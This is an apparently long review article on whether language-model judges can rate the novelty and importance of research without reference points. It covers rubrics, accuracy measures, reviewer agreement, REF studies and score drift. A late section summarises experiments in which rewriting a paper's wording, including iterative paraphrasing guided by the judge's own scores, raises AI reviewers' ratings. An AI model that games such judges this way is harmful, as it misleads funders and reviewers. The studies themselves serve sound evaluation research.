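# Can language models judge innovativeness and importance without reference points?

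## Ratings, reference points and how a judge is tested

People increasingly ask large language models to score research ideas, papers and funding proposals for qualities such as novelty and importance. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge, and a model used this way is a judge model. The prompt can be as short as "rate this research idea's novelty from 1 to 5", followed by a paragraph describing the idea. Some automated research systems use the scores to decide which ideas to pursue, as Liu and Zhai (2026) describe in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*.

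Suppose the model answers 4. The request did not specify which earlier work to compare the idea with, so the 4 could mean that the idea is new compared with everything in print, or only new for its subfield. The request also did not specify an audience. A standard statistical method applied to medieval tax records may be new to historians but routine to statisticians. The request did not give a date either. A 2016 proposal to build a translation system from attention layers alone, the design behind most of today's language models, would have deserved a top mark, but the same proposal now describes a textbook method. The date also matters because a judge model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

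Novelty is how far an item differs from what existed at a stated date. The item may contain a new element of knowledge or an untried combination of known elements. Many writers use "originality" for the same quality, and Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, note that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Liu and Zhai hold that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work, and they turn this into a test. They keep the paper fixed and change the pool of earlier papers. If s(P, C) is the score of paper P against pool C, adding a copy of P to the pool should lower the score: s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C). The score should rise when the pool comes from a distant field and fall when the pool moves later in time. If someone asks a model for a rating without supplying a pool, the pool is whatever the model absorbed in training, which that person can't inspect or edit.

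Importance is how much an item matters to a stated community or purpose. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade research from UK universities, calls it significance. REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) defines it as actual or potential influence on scholarly thought or on policy and practice. An article can have plenty of influence on scholarly thought and none on policy or practice, so an importance score needs a stated purpose, just as a novelty score needs a stated literature.

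Official forms often combine innovativeness and importance. The REF defines originality as an "important and innovative contribution", and in 2022 and 2023 the machine-learning conference ICLR asked its reviewers to give a single score for "technical novelty and significance". A score labelled novelty may therefore also reflect importance.

### Kinds of anchor

An anchor is anything outside the judge model that fixes what a score means. The most basic kind is a verbal rubric, which defines each level in words but gives no examples. In Schopf and Färber's rubric, an idea scores 3 if its aspects already exist, though it may combine known approaches in new ways, and 4 if it has aspects not present in existing work. This is clearer than a bare number, but the judge must still know the existing work and decide how large an "aspect" must be to count.

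The REF's star levels have the same limitation. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the instructions given to ChatGPT in its experiment: four stars for "world-leading" quality, three for "internationally excellent" quality that falls short of the highest standards, and so on. The REF 2021 panels explain in their criteria that these words refer to standards of quality, not to a subject's geographical scope or where the research was done or published. Each panel also explains the levels in its own terms. For four stars, the physical sciences and engineering panel looks for qualities such as "great novelty in developing new thinking, new techniques or novel results", while the arts and humanities panel also looks for influence on "practices" and "audiences". A rubric is part of the instructions, so a score based only on the rubric and the item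 still counts as an unaided rating, meaning one with no anchor beyond the instructions.

Prior literature is a more substantial anchor. A system can search for related documents and give them to the judge model, a step known as retrieval. This determines what the idea is compared with and, if the search excludes later papers, the cutoff date for the comparison. The judge still needs a standard for how different the idea must be from those papers to earn a 4.

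Rated examples address that gap. A human reference set consists of items that people have already rated or produced, so the judge has examples of what those people considered a 2 or a 4. But a new item can still fall between two examples. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) prints the reasoning of one model, Qwen3 32B, which had sample articles for each REF score and a new article on dental materials to grade. The model first gave the article three stars for originality, then considered four because of an innovative screening technique.

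The last kind of anchor is a comparison item. Pointwise scoring rates one item at a time, while pairwise comparison picks which of two items has more of a quality. Lin, Peng and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, tried both on pairs of papers, asking either for a score for each paper or for which paper was more novel. A pairwise judge needs no scale, but its verdict covers only the two items compared, so the winner may still not be novel. The number of pairs also grows quickly, and 100 proposals make 4,950 pairs. The order of presentation can affect the verdict, so careful experimenters run each pair in both orders.

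### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is how often a judge gives the same answer to the same item. Drift is a change in score caused by something other than the item, such as the wording of the prompt, a repeated run or a change of model. Accuracy is how well the judge's answers match a chosen standard, usually expert judgement.

A judge that answers 4 to every request is perfectly consistent and never drifts, but its scores carry no information because a brilliant idea and a copied one both get a 4. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that consistency also doesn't show whether the rule a judge faithfully applies is right.

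Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models, mostly on which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, meaning they nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. But part of that consistency was a preference for answers in a particular position. The share of verdicts going to that position differed from an even split by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

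A fuller test must therefore also check that the score changes when the quality being judged changes. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves that quality untouched and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that did well on the first condition averaged 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second. Consistency is still worth checking first, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends, because a judge whose scores vary at random cannot match any standard closely unless its scores are averaged over many runs.

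### Measuring accuracy

Studies of judge models report accuracy in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the gap between an item's two ranks. If experts order four ideas A, B, C, D and the judge orders them A, C, B, D, the gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the squares add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Rank correlation ignores the scale, so a judge that scored every idea one point higher than the experts did would still get a correlation of 1. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, uses this property to find out why judges disagree. If they only used different scales, their scores would differ but their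 rankings would match.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's scores and the standard, which rank correlation does not measure. If experts give three ideas 2, 3 and 5 and the judge gives 3, 3 and 4, the errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the mean is 0.67.

Macro-F1 treats each score as a category and averages the F1 of all categories with equal weight. The F1 of a category is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of items deserving the label that receive it. If eight of ten ideas are novel and a judge calls all ten novel, it is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "novel" and 0 for "not novel".

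The always-4 judge shows why one measure is seldom enough. Schopf and Färber's test set has 277 ideas, with 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 of them at levels 1 to 5. Always answering 4 would give a macro-F1 of about 9 out of 100 and a mean absolute error of 1.03. Always answering 3 would reduce the error to 0.86, below the 0.93 of GPT-5, the model with the highest macro-F1 (17.2) in their study. A judge can therefore achieve an average error of less than one point on a five-point scale without reading the ideas. Rank correlation is undefined for a judge that gives every idea the same score.

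### What counts as the right answer

All of these measures need a standard, and nobody has direct access to an idea's true novelty. Researchers use several substitutes.

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its ratings with human reviewers' scores. These scores combine novelty with significance, and they also tend to follow the reviewer's opinion of the whole paper. Liu and Zhai took ICLR papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Whether a paper was in the high or low group correctly predicted the conference's decision for 93.5% of papers in the technical-novelty sample and 97% in the empirical-novelty sample. A judge could therefore do well on these papers by recognising good work in general, even if it couldn't assess novelty.

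Reviewers' written remarks give reasons as well as a verdict, but they are scattered and often vague. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) gathered the novelty comments on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them into coherent assessments, and used those as the right answers. The standard is partly a language model's summary of what reviewers wrote, and some remarks contain little to summarise. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a trial that sent reviewers automated advice on their reviews, lists "The proposed method is not innovative enough" as a typical comment in need of improvement. Like the bare request for a score, this comment omits the work used for comparison.

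Departmental averages make very large studies possible. The REF deleted its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, gave each of 99,245 articles the mean score of the department that submitted it. A department's best and worst articles therefore get the same score. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) defends the method by arguing that a higher correlation with the averages implies a higher correlation with the unknown article scores, provided there is no bias. This condition matters because a judge's scores could also match the averages well if it picked up on the topics or prose style of strong departments.

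Citations record what later researchers used. Citation counts don't separate novelty from impact, as Liu and Zhai observe, and they take time to accumulate. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes a system for assessing the novelty of papers, cites evidence that novel research tends to gain recognition late, so counts from the first few years are a poor guide. REF 2021 let some panels use citations, but only as part of the evidence on academic significance.

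Publication order is the easiest standard to apply. Lin and colleagues built 15,000 pairs of papers from the same field, two to ten years apart, and assumed that the later paper was the more novel. This gives a clear answer for every pair without human raters. But it also counts a routine paper from 2023 as more novel than a founding paper from 2013. If novelty means difference from what existed when a paper appeared, the founding paper should rank higher, so a judge with a good sense of novelty would sometimes be marked wrong.

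### How far human reviewers agree

Most of these standards rest on human opinions, which differ a great deal when it comes to research. Raw agreement rates understate these differences, because two people who reject most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two reviewers who each accept a quarter of papers at random will agree on 62.5% of them. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.075/0.375, or 0.2. The correction can be large for judge models too. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement with human verdicts on one popular set of chatbot comparisons corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

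Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa between reviewers was 0.17. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, meaning that about a third of the variation in ratings reflected agreement about the manuscripts and the rest came from disagreement. The real figures may be lower, since small studies reported higher agreement than large ones, which suggests that journals were more willing to publish studies that found high agreement. In contrast, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that Cohen's kappa understates agreement, and reports that reviewers at one German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection.

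*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, in which a random tenth of submissions went to two independent committees. Of the 882 papers in the analysis, 203 (23%) got opposite decisions, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. This gives a kappa of about 0.34. Around half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other, much as in the 2014 version of the experiment. When the organisers asked committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. Agreement was poorest at the top, where one committee picked 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, with three in common. Human experts therefore give the least stable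 guidance on exceptional papers, which is a problem for anyone who wants a judge model to find exceptional ideas.

These figures concern the overall merit of papers. Afzal and colleagues found that two human reviewers of the same paper reached the same conclusion about its novelty 62.8% of the time.

### The best score a judge can reach

Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any judge can appear to do. A reviewer's score can be modelled as the sum of a value that all reviewers share and a personal deviation. If r is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from the shared value, a judge that reported this value exactly would have a correlation of √r with one reviewer's scores. With Bornmann and colleagues' figure of 0.34 for r, the ceiling is √0.34, or about 0.58. A correlation of 0.5 with single reviewers would therefore be close to the best possible result, even though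 it looks mediocre.

The common claim that a judge "exceeds human agreement" is weaker than it sounds. Two reviewers' ratings correlate at only r, here 0.34, because both include personal deviations. A judge with a correlation of 0.45 agrees with a reviewer better than a second reviewer does, but is still well below the ceiling.

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels some of their individual deviations and raises the ceiling. At NeurIPS, the mean scores of the two committees, usually with three or more reviewers each, had a correlation of 0.586, so the ceiling against one committee's mean is about 0.77. Discarding disputed papers also raises the ceiling. Schopf and Färber dropped every submission whose reviewers differed by more than one point, leaving 3,535 of 6,410. The remaining scores are more consistent, but the test no longer includes the contested ideas, where a second opinion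 would be most useful.

The calculation treats personal deviations as noise, but some researchers who study peer review reject that premise. Bornmann and colleagues quote Liv Langfeldt's view that low agreement on a panel may be a sign of competence, since a good panel represents a range of views about what is valuable. If a theorist and an engineer disagree about an idea because it is new to one and familiar to the other, their average rating describes neither opinion. The calculation also counts biases that reviewers have in common as part of the shared value, so if they all favour polished writing, a judge with the same bias gets credit for it.

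## The case that unaided ratings are informative

Researchers who defend unaided ratings claim that if a model scores a few hundred articles without being given earlier papers or rated examples, the articles it ranks near the top will tend to be ones that experts also rate highly. They defend only this ordering, not the scores themselves. They accept that a model's 3 may not mean the same as an expert's 3, and that the same model may give the same article a 4 the next day.

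Most of the evidence comes from Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his co-authors. They ask ChatGPT and other models to score journal articles that UK universities submitted to REF 2021. The instructions repeat the REF's four star levels and its definitions of originality, significance and rigour, and the model usually sees only the title and abstract. The REF gave each article a single score for all three qualities, so these experiments mainly test whether a model can rank articles by overall quality and provide less evidence about whether it can judge novelty or importance separately.

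### Scores for 2,780 articles

In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Ehsan Mohammadi drew 500 articles from each of six health and life science fields, for a total of 2,780 different articles because some appeared in more than one field. Thirteen models scored them. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the average REF score of the department that submitted each article, and with scores Thelwall had given every article before the tests. He has published in four of the six fields but is not an expert in any of them, and a non-expert may rely on the same cues in the text as a model does.

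The models' scores fell in a narrow range. No model gave an article one star, and two stars were rare. Thelwall and Mohammadi therefore disregard measures such as F1 and rely on rank correlation alone.

The models' rankings were informative. The correlation between Thelwall's own scores and the average score across all the models, including some runs with rated examples in the prompt, ranged from 0.39 in clinical medicine to 0.55 in agriculture, food and veterinary sciences. If Thelwall's scores are about as reliable as a typical journal reviewer's, no judge's scores could correlate with them much above 0.58. The models' correlations with the departmental averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.53.

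Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family, except when the smaller model had only about a billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had no clear advantage and took roughly five to ten times as long. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that an abstract may contain too little to reason about. The reasoning models they tested date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones might do better, especially with more text to read.

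### What a departmental average hides

Using departmental averages makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Every article is assigned its department's average score, so even a model that reproduced the panel's score for each article would not match this standard perfectly.

The size of the effect depends on how much departments differ. Let b be the share of the variation in article scores that lies between departments, and let ρ be the model's correlation with the true article scores. If the model's errors are unrelated to the department, its correlation with the departmental averages is ρ√b.

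Clinical medicine shows how much departmental averaging can lower the correlation. An early study of the REF articles, *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024), found some ability in every field except clinical medicine. Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, later obtained a correlation of 0.134 in that field. The theoretical maximum was 0.226, because only about 5% of the variation lies between departments. Dividing 0.134 by 0.226 gives a respectable estimated correlation of 0.59 with the scores of individual articles.

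The same division also magnifies any bias. If 0.05 of the 0.134 came from a preference for the topics or prose style of strong departments, the estimate would fall from 0.59 to 0.37. Nobody can check directly for such a preference without the deleted article scores.

One result in Thelwall and Mohammadi's data may be a sign of such a bias. In clinical medicine, the averaged model scores had a correlation of 0.39 with Thelwall's scores and 0.15 with the departmental averages, a drop consistent with dampening. In psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.53, although dampening alone should have made the correlation with the departmental averages lower. Either Thelwall's scores are a poorer guide in that field, or the models respond to something that its strong departments have in common.

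### Why averaging repeated scores helps

Thelwall and Mohammadi compared a single score with the average of five scores from the same prompt in 16 settings. The average had the higher correlation in all of them, whereas most adjustments in this field help some models and hurt others.

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, by Thelwall and Yunhan Yang, offers an explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and, in normal use, picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single answer of three stars does not show what the probabilities were. If 30 runs all give three stars, the model assigns that score a high probability. If five of the 30 give four stars, the article may be better than a typical three-star article.

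If the model gives article A four stars with probability 0.2 and article B four stars with probability 0.3, and otherwise gives three, their long-run averages are 3.2 and 3.3, so B should rank higher. In a single run, B scores higher only if it gets four stars and A gets three, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With more runs, the number of four-star answers for each article follows a binomial distribution, and the chances are as follows.

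| Runs per article | B ahead (correct) | Tie | A ahead (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| 30 | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Much of the early gain comes from breaking ties. Some ties break the wrong way, so the wrong order is more common at five runs than at one. But among untied results, the correct share rises from 63% at one run to 69% at five and 84% at 30. Getting the order right 94% of the time would take about 100 runs per article. Averages of five runs are therefore useful for sorting a long list but a poor basis for choosing between two close candidates.

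Averaging makes scores more consistent whatever the model is responding to. It makes them more accurate only if B is the better article. If the model scores B higher because of its confident prose, averaging 100 runs will measure that preference more precisely than averaging five.

The software can sometimes report the probability of each score directly, which is faster than estimating it by running the prompt many times. Thelwall and Yang tried this with ChatGPT 4o-mini on 96,800 REF articles. For each answer, they weighted the possible scores by their probabilities, so a 70% chance of three stars and a 30% chance of four became 3.3. This slightly improved the correlation with the departmental averages. The probabilities still vary somewhat between runs, partly because they depend on what the model has already written in its answer.

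Asking ChatGPT to state the percentage chance of each star level substantially lowered the correlation. Its stated uncertainty was thus a worse guide than the probabilities behind its answers. Averaging an unaided model's scores is a better way to get a finer scale than asking it to state its uncertainty.

### Results outside the REF

The order is less informative in some other settings. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, averaged 30 ChatGPT scores for each paper, again from titles and abstracts, and compared the averages with reviewers' verdicts on three platforms. The rank correlation was 0.38 for ICLR and 0.00 for the publisher F1000Research. When the model received the full texts, the correlations rose to 0.46 and 0.09, respectively.

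The third platform, the journal SciPost Physics, has reviewers rate separate qualities. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.25 for originality and 0.20 for significance. These correlations are more direct evidence about novelty and importance than the REF results, and they are lower than most of the correlations for overall quality. Disagreement among reviewers also limits how high they can be, so they don't show that the model missed most of what reviewers could see.

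*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a case in which model ratings barely separated weak manuscripts from strong ones. Human reviewers had separated the groups clearly, with averages of 6.8 for the manuscripts they plainly wanted to accept, 5.4 for the borderline ones and 3.4 for those they plainly wanted to reject. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, read the same manuscripts without the figures, and their mean scores for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2. When Qwen2.5-VL also received the figures, it gave its highest mean score, 8.1, to a group that human reviewers had rated at 5.6.

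Bunched scores are therefore a harmless difference of scale only if the small gaps between them track quality. If they do, rank correlation can recover an order from the scores. The gaps seem to track quality for the REF articles in most fields, but they did not for the manuscripts in this audit.

### Whether the models respond to quality or to wording

A model that sees only an abstract can't check what the authors say about their work, but it could still rank papers fairly well by how strongly their authors promote them. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, by some of the researchers who found the signal, concludes that ChatGPT is probably drawing on authors' claims in abstracts and not evaluating originality, significance and rigour at all.

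The results with full texts fit this suspicion. Kousha and Thelwall cite several studies, including a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with individual reviewers by Thelwall and Ali, in which scores based on titles and abstracts were at least as accurate as scores based on full texts. They suggest that the extra detail in full texts may distract current models. But that detail includes the methods and data, which an expert would want to examine before deciding whether a claim holds up. Kousha and Thelwall also note that when ChatGPT wrote quality reports on retracted articles, it mentioned neither the retractions nor the relevant problems.

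To see how novelty claims relate to scores, Kousha and Thelwall searched the abstracts of 99,245 REF articles for phrases such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence". They began with 30,303 common three-word sequences. A small language model picked out 810 that might indicate a claim of novelty, and the researchers kept the 282 that both judged to be clear cases. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of these phrases.

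Those abstracts received higher overall scores from ChatGPT in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. The average difference ranged from 0.080 points in health and life sciences to 0.106 in social sciences. This is small on a scale from one to four, but it can affect the order of articles because the models' scores are close together. It is about the same as the gap between articles A and B in the example above.

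Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored higher mostly on originality. In health and life sciences, they scored 0.116 points higher on originality, 0.023 on significance and 0.002 on rigour. The originality gap was the largest of the three in 30 of the 34 REF fields. The four exceptions were arts and humanities fields in which at most 57 abstracts contained a novelty phrase.

This pattern would appear if ChatGPT gave credit for the words alone, but also if it judged originality perfectly, since researchers who find something new usually say so. Abstract length may also contribute, because longer abstracts have more room for a novelty phrase and may score higher for other reasons. Abstracts with several kinds of novelty phrase scored even higher on originality, but an article that reports the first use of a new method to produce a new treatment may well deserve a higher score.

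Kousha and Thelwall tried to separate the explanations by comparing each article's rank under ChatGPT with its rank under the departmental average. Abstracts with novelty phrases gained more from ChatGPT's ranking in 33 of the 34 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. This doesn't settle the matter, because an article that really is better than its department's average would also rise under a perfect judge.

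*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), by the same two researchers, examined the readability of the abstracts. In many fields, complex language was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the departmental averages. The innocent explanation is less plausible here, since difficult prose is not a REF criterion. But dampening weakens any association with the departmental averages, so this comparison has the same limitation as the one for novelty phrases.

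### Experiments that change only the wording

To test for causation, one can rewrite a paper without changing the research and see whether its score changes. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, taking 20 from each of six bands of human rating so that weak and strong papers were equally represented. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper in full. One version presented the novelty of the work more assertively and another more cautiously, with instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning the same. Other pairs of versions varied the emphasis on evidence, the breadth of the claims and three other aspects of style. Five models then reviewed all the versions on a ten-point scale.

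Under a standard review prompt, assertive novelty framing raised the overall score by an average of 0.13 points and cautious framing lowered it by 0.34, so the two versions of the same research ended up almost half a point apart. Across all conditions, the assertive version was 12 percentage points more likely to score 6 or higher, roughly the level of an acceptable paper. Only the emphasis on evidence had a larger effect.

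Most of the novelty effect comes from cautious wording lowering scores. On average, overstating an ordinary result raises its score only a little, by less than appropriate reserve lowers the score of a new result. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to find original work by careful researchers.

A stricter prompt, which told the reviewing models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, didn't make them less sensitive to wording. It lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points, but the gap between the assertive and cautious versions grew slightly, to 0.61.

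Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its scores for GPT-5.5's assertive rewrites, so the same edit could raise a paper's score with one judge and lower it with another. Li and colleagues also found that low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, whether the rewrite was assertive or cautious. Some of that movement is probably chance, because a judge whose scores vary at random will usually follow an extreme score with a less extreme one, even if the paper hasn't changed. Comparing the assertive and cautious versions avoids this problem because both start from the same original.

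Kousha and Thelwall summarise three other experiments with similar results:

- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the abstracts of 80 rejected papers, half by people and half by AI. Ratings went up when the new abstract rephrased the old one, emphasised its novelty or overclaimed. Rewriting also raised the ratings of 20 papers from *Nature Communications*.
- Kaneko (2026) paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts again and again, using the reviewing models' scores as feedback. Ratings from three models rose although the rest of each paper stayed the same.
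- Yang and colleagues (2026) revised the presentation of more than 500 unpublished preprints and obtained higher scores without any new evidence.

Together, these experiments show that changing a paper's wording can change its score, but not how much of the REF correlation wording explains. Nearly all the papers come from machine learning and neighbouring fields, and in some experiments the rewriter was searching for a higher score, which ordinary authors have not been doing. Li and colleagues' software checked that citations, equations and figures survived the rewriting, but it did not check that the scientific meaning was preserved, as the rewriter had been instructed. Some cautious versions may therefore have weakened the claims as well as toned down the wording.

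### The defenders' reply

Kousha and Thelwall argue that originality is one of the REF's criteria, so a model should respond to evidence of it, including an author's statement that a result is the first of its kind. They are concerned about cases where the model accepts the statement without assessing the contribution itself.

This defence works as long as authors' claims are roughly honest. In the REF 2021 articles they may have been, since their authors were writing for human readers before ChatGPT existed. That would change if a model's scores affected careers or funding. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* predicts that authors would learn to exaggerate originality, significance and rigour in their abstracts to get higher scores, which would make abstracts less useful to everyone else. A correlation measured on old abstracts can't be relied on to hold once authors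 know that a model will grade them.

Defenders of unaided ratings recommend limited uses for them. Thelwall and Mohammadi consider even averaged scores unreliable for individual articles and think they are mainly useful for ranking, such as showing that one article probably belongs above another or within the top 5%. They would normally use the rank to support an expert who is unsure, and would give it less weight in fields where it correlates weakly with expert judgement.

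The REF's organisers are more cautious still. In Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run the exercise, says too much money depends on the results for the REF to be a testing ground. She expects winning public acceptance for AI tools in the next assessment to be "a large challenge", and says the assessment after 2029 won't adopt a radically different method until the funders have tested it.

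## The case that unaided scores have no fixed meaning

Defenders of unaided ratings rely on the order of a model's scores rather than their values. Critics reply that without reference points, the judge model has to supply its own scale, which changes with the prompt, the run and the choice of model. If so, nobody can safely compare a 4 from one prompt with a 4 from another, or with a pass mark set in advance.

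Drift in the scores undermines the defenders' claim only if it changes how the ideas rank, which a uniform shift would not do. The critics point to scores that differ between identical runs, scores that cluster in a narrow high range, and verdicts that flip when the wording changes. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. Much of the evidence concerns the general quality of chatbot answers rather than novelty.

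### Different scores from identical requests

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Even the most consistent judges gave an answer their own most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. Training a model specifically as a judge did not guarantee consistency, since Selene 70B and Prometheus-v2 were both trained this way, yet Selene was among the most consistent and Prometheus among the least.

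In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of chatbot answers to 29 questions, repeating each request 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict. Around a third of the questions produced no differing verdicts, while more than a quarter had over 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so these were hard cases.

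The same judges scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. Differences between repeated scores of the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the variation, and differences between questions accounted for the rest. The answers averaged above 9, and a more varied set would lower that percentage. The margin of error on a single score, about 1.2 points either way, is more useful for deciding between two close candidates.

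Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most probable word every time. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the share of dissenting verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Some variation probably remains because of how a provider's computers group requests and round their calculations.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, and an unchanged rerun altered the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of them. This is higher than Yagubyan's 13.6%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Yorke counted disagreements between two runs, while Yagubyan counted departures from the majority verdict. A judge that departs from its majority verdict 14% of the time will disagree with itself in about 24% of pairs of runs. The overall score in Yorke's test moved by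 only about one point out of 100 because the changes almost cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The average score of a hundred research ideas could likewise be stable while the individual scores were not.

Yorke's reruns changed 43.4% of the outcomes that a separate run had rated as ties, but only about 5% of those with a wide margin. If judgements of novelty behave similarly, a plainly derivative idea will usually get the same verdict when rerun. Verdicts near the cut-off, where a funder most needs a reliable answer, will be unstable.

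A small test of creativity gave worse results. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge each of 20 solutions to practical problems three times. Some of the solutions were conventional and some were not. The three verdicts agreed for eight solutions (40%), whereas random guessing between two labels would produce agreement for five on average. More than half of the eight consistent verdicts were wrong, so the model was both consistent and right in about three cases.

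### Scores that bunch together

Even a perfectly consistent judge can bunch its scores together. In an experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, the better of two answers almost always scored highly, often above 8 out of 10, and the worse one scored only slightly lower. They suggest that judges score generously because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

The result is many ties. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often each judge scored the answer that GPT-4 had preferred above the other answer (strict agreement), and how often it scored that answer at least as high (lenient agreement). On a five-point scale, strict agreement was 50.1% for Llama 70B and 16.9% for InternLM2.5 20B, while lenient agreement was 92.6% and 85.9%. The difference between the two measures is the share of ties, which was 42.5% for Llama 70B and 69.0% for InternLM2.5 20B.

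| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama and InternLM look alike on the lenient measure, but Llama's scores are more informative. When Llama gave the two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 more than 80% of the time on either scale, so there was a usable order behind its bunched scores, as the defenders would predict. InternLM did barely better than chance. A ten-point scale broke half of its ties, but as many the wrong way as the right way.

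Girrbach and colleagues propose deriving a score from the model's probabilities or internal activity instead of using the score it writes. One method weights each possible score by the probability the model assigns to it, much as Thelwall and Yang did with REF articles. Another asks the model whether the answer being judged is good and uses the probability of "yes". A third trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the model's internal activity.

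The first two methods matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings at picking the better answer, improving average accuracy by up to five percentage points. The probability of "yes" was a poor measure of an answer's quality because it tended to be close to 0 or 1. Probes helped when a model's stated probabilities were misleading, but they need labelled training examples, which bring in a standard from outside the judge.

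These methods largely remove chance variation and most ties, because the same input gives the same finely graded number. But a different prompt gives different probabilities, and reporting a weighted score of 3.72 instead of a plain 4 adds precision without making it clearer what earns a 4.

Scores also bunch together when judges rate creativity. Lu and colleagues found that when they gave judges scoring criteria for novelty alone, the scores fell in the middle and upper part of the range and were sometimes nearly identical for every item. When they had several models rate the contribution of ICLR papers, Claude 3 Haiku gave almost every group of papers an average of 4 out of 4, whether or not the conference had accepted them.

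### Verdicts that change with the wording

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the verdict. Lu and colleagues asked a judge whether a solution was conventional, and then whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the answers contradicted each other. Yagubyan tried two versions of a request to compare answers fairly, one with added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict differed between the two versions in five of 20 cases.

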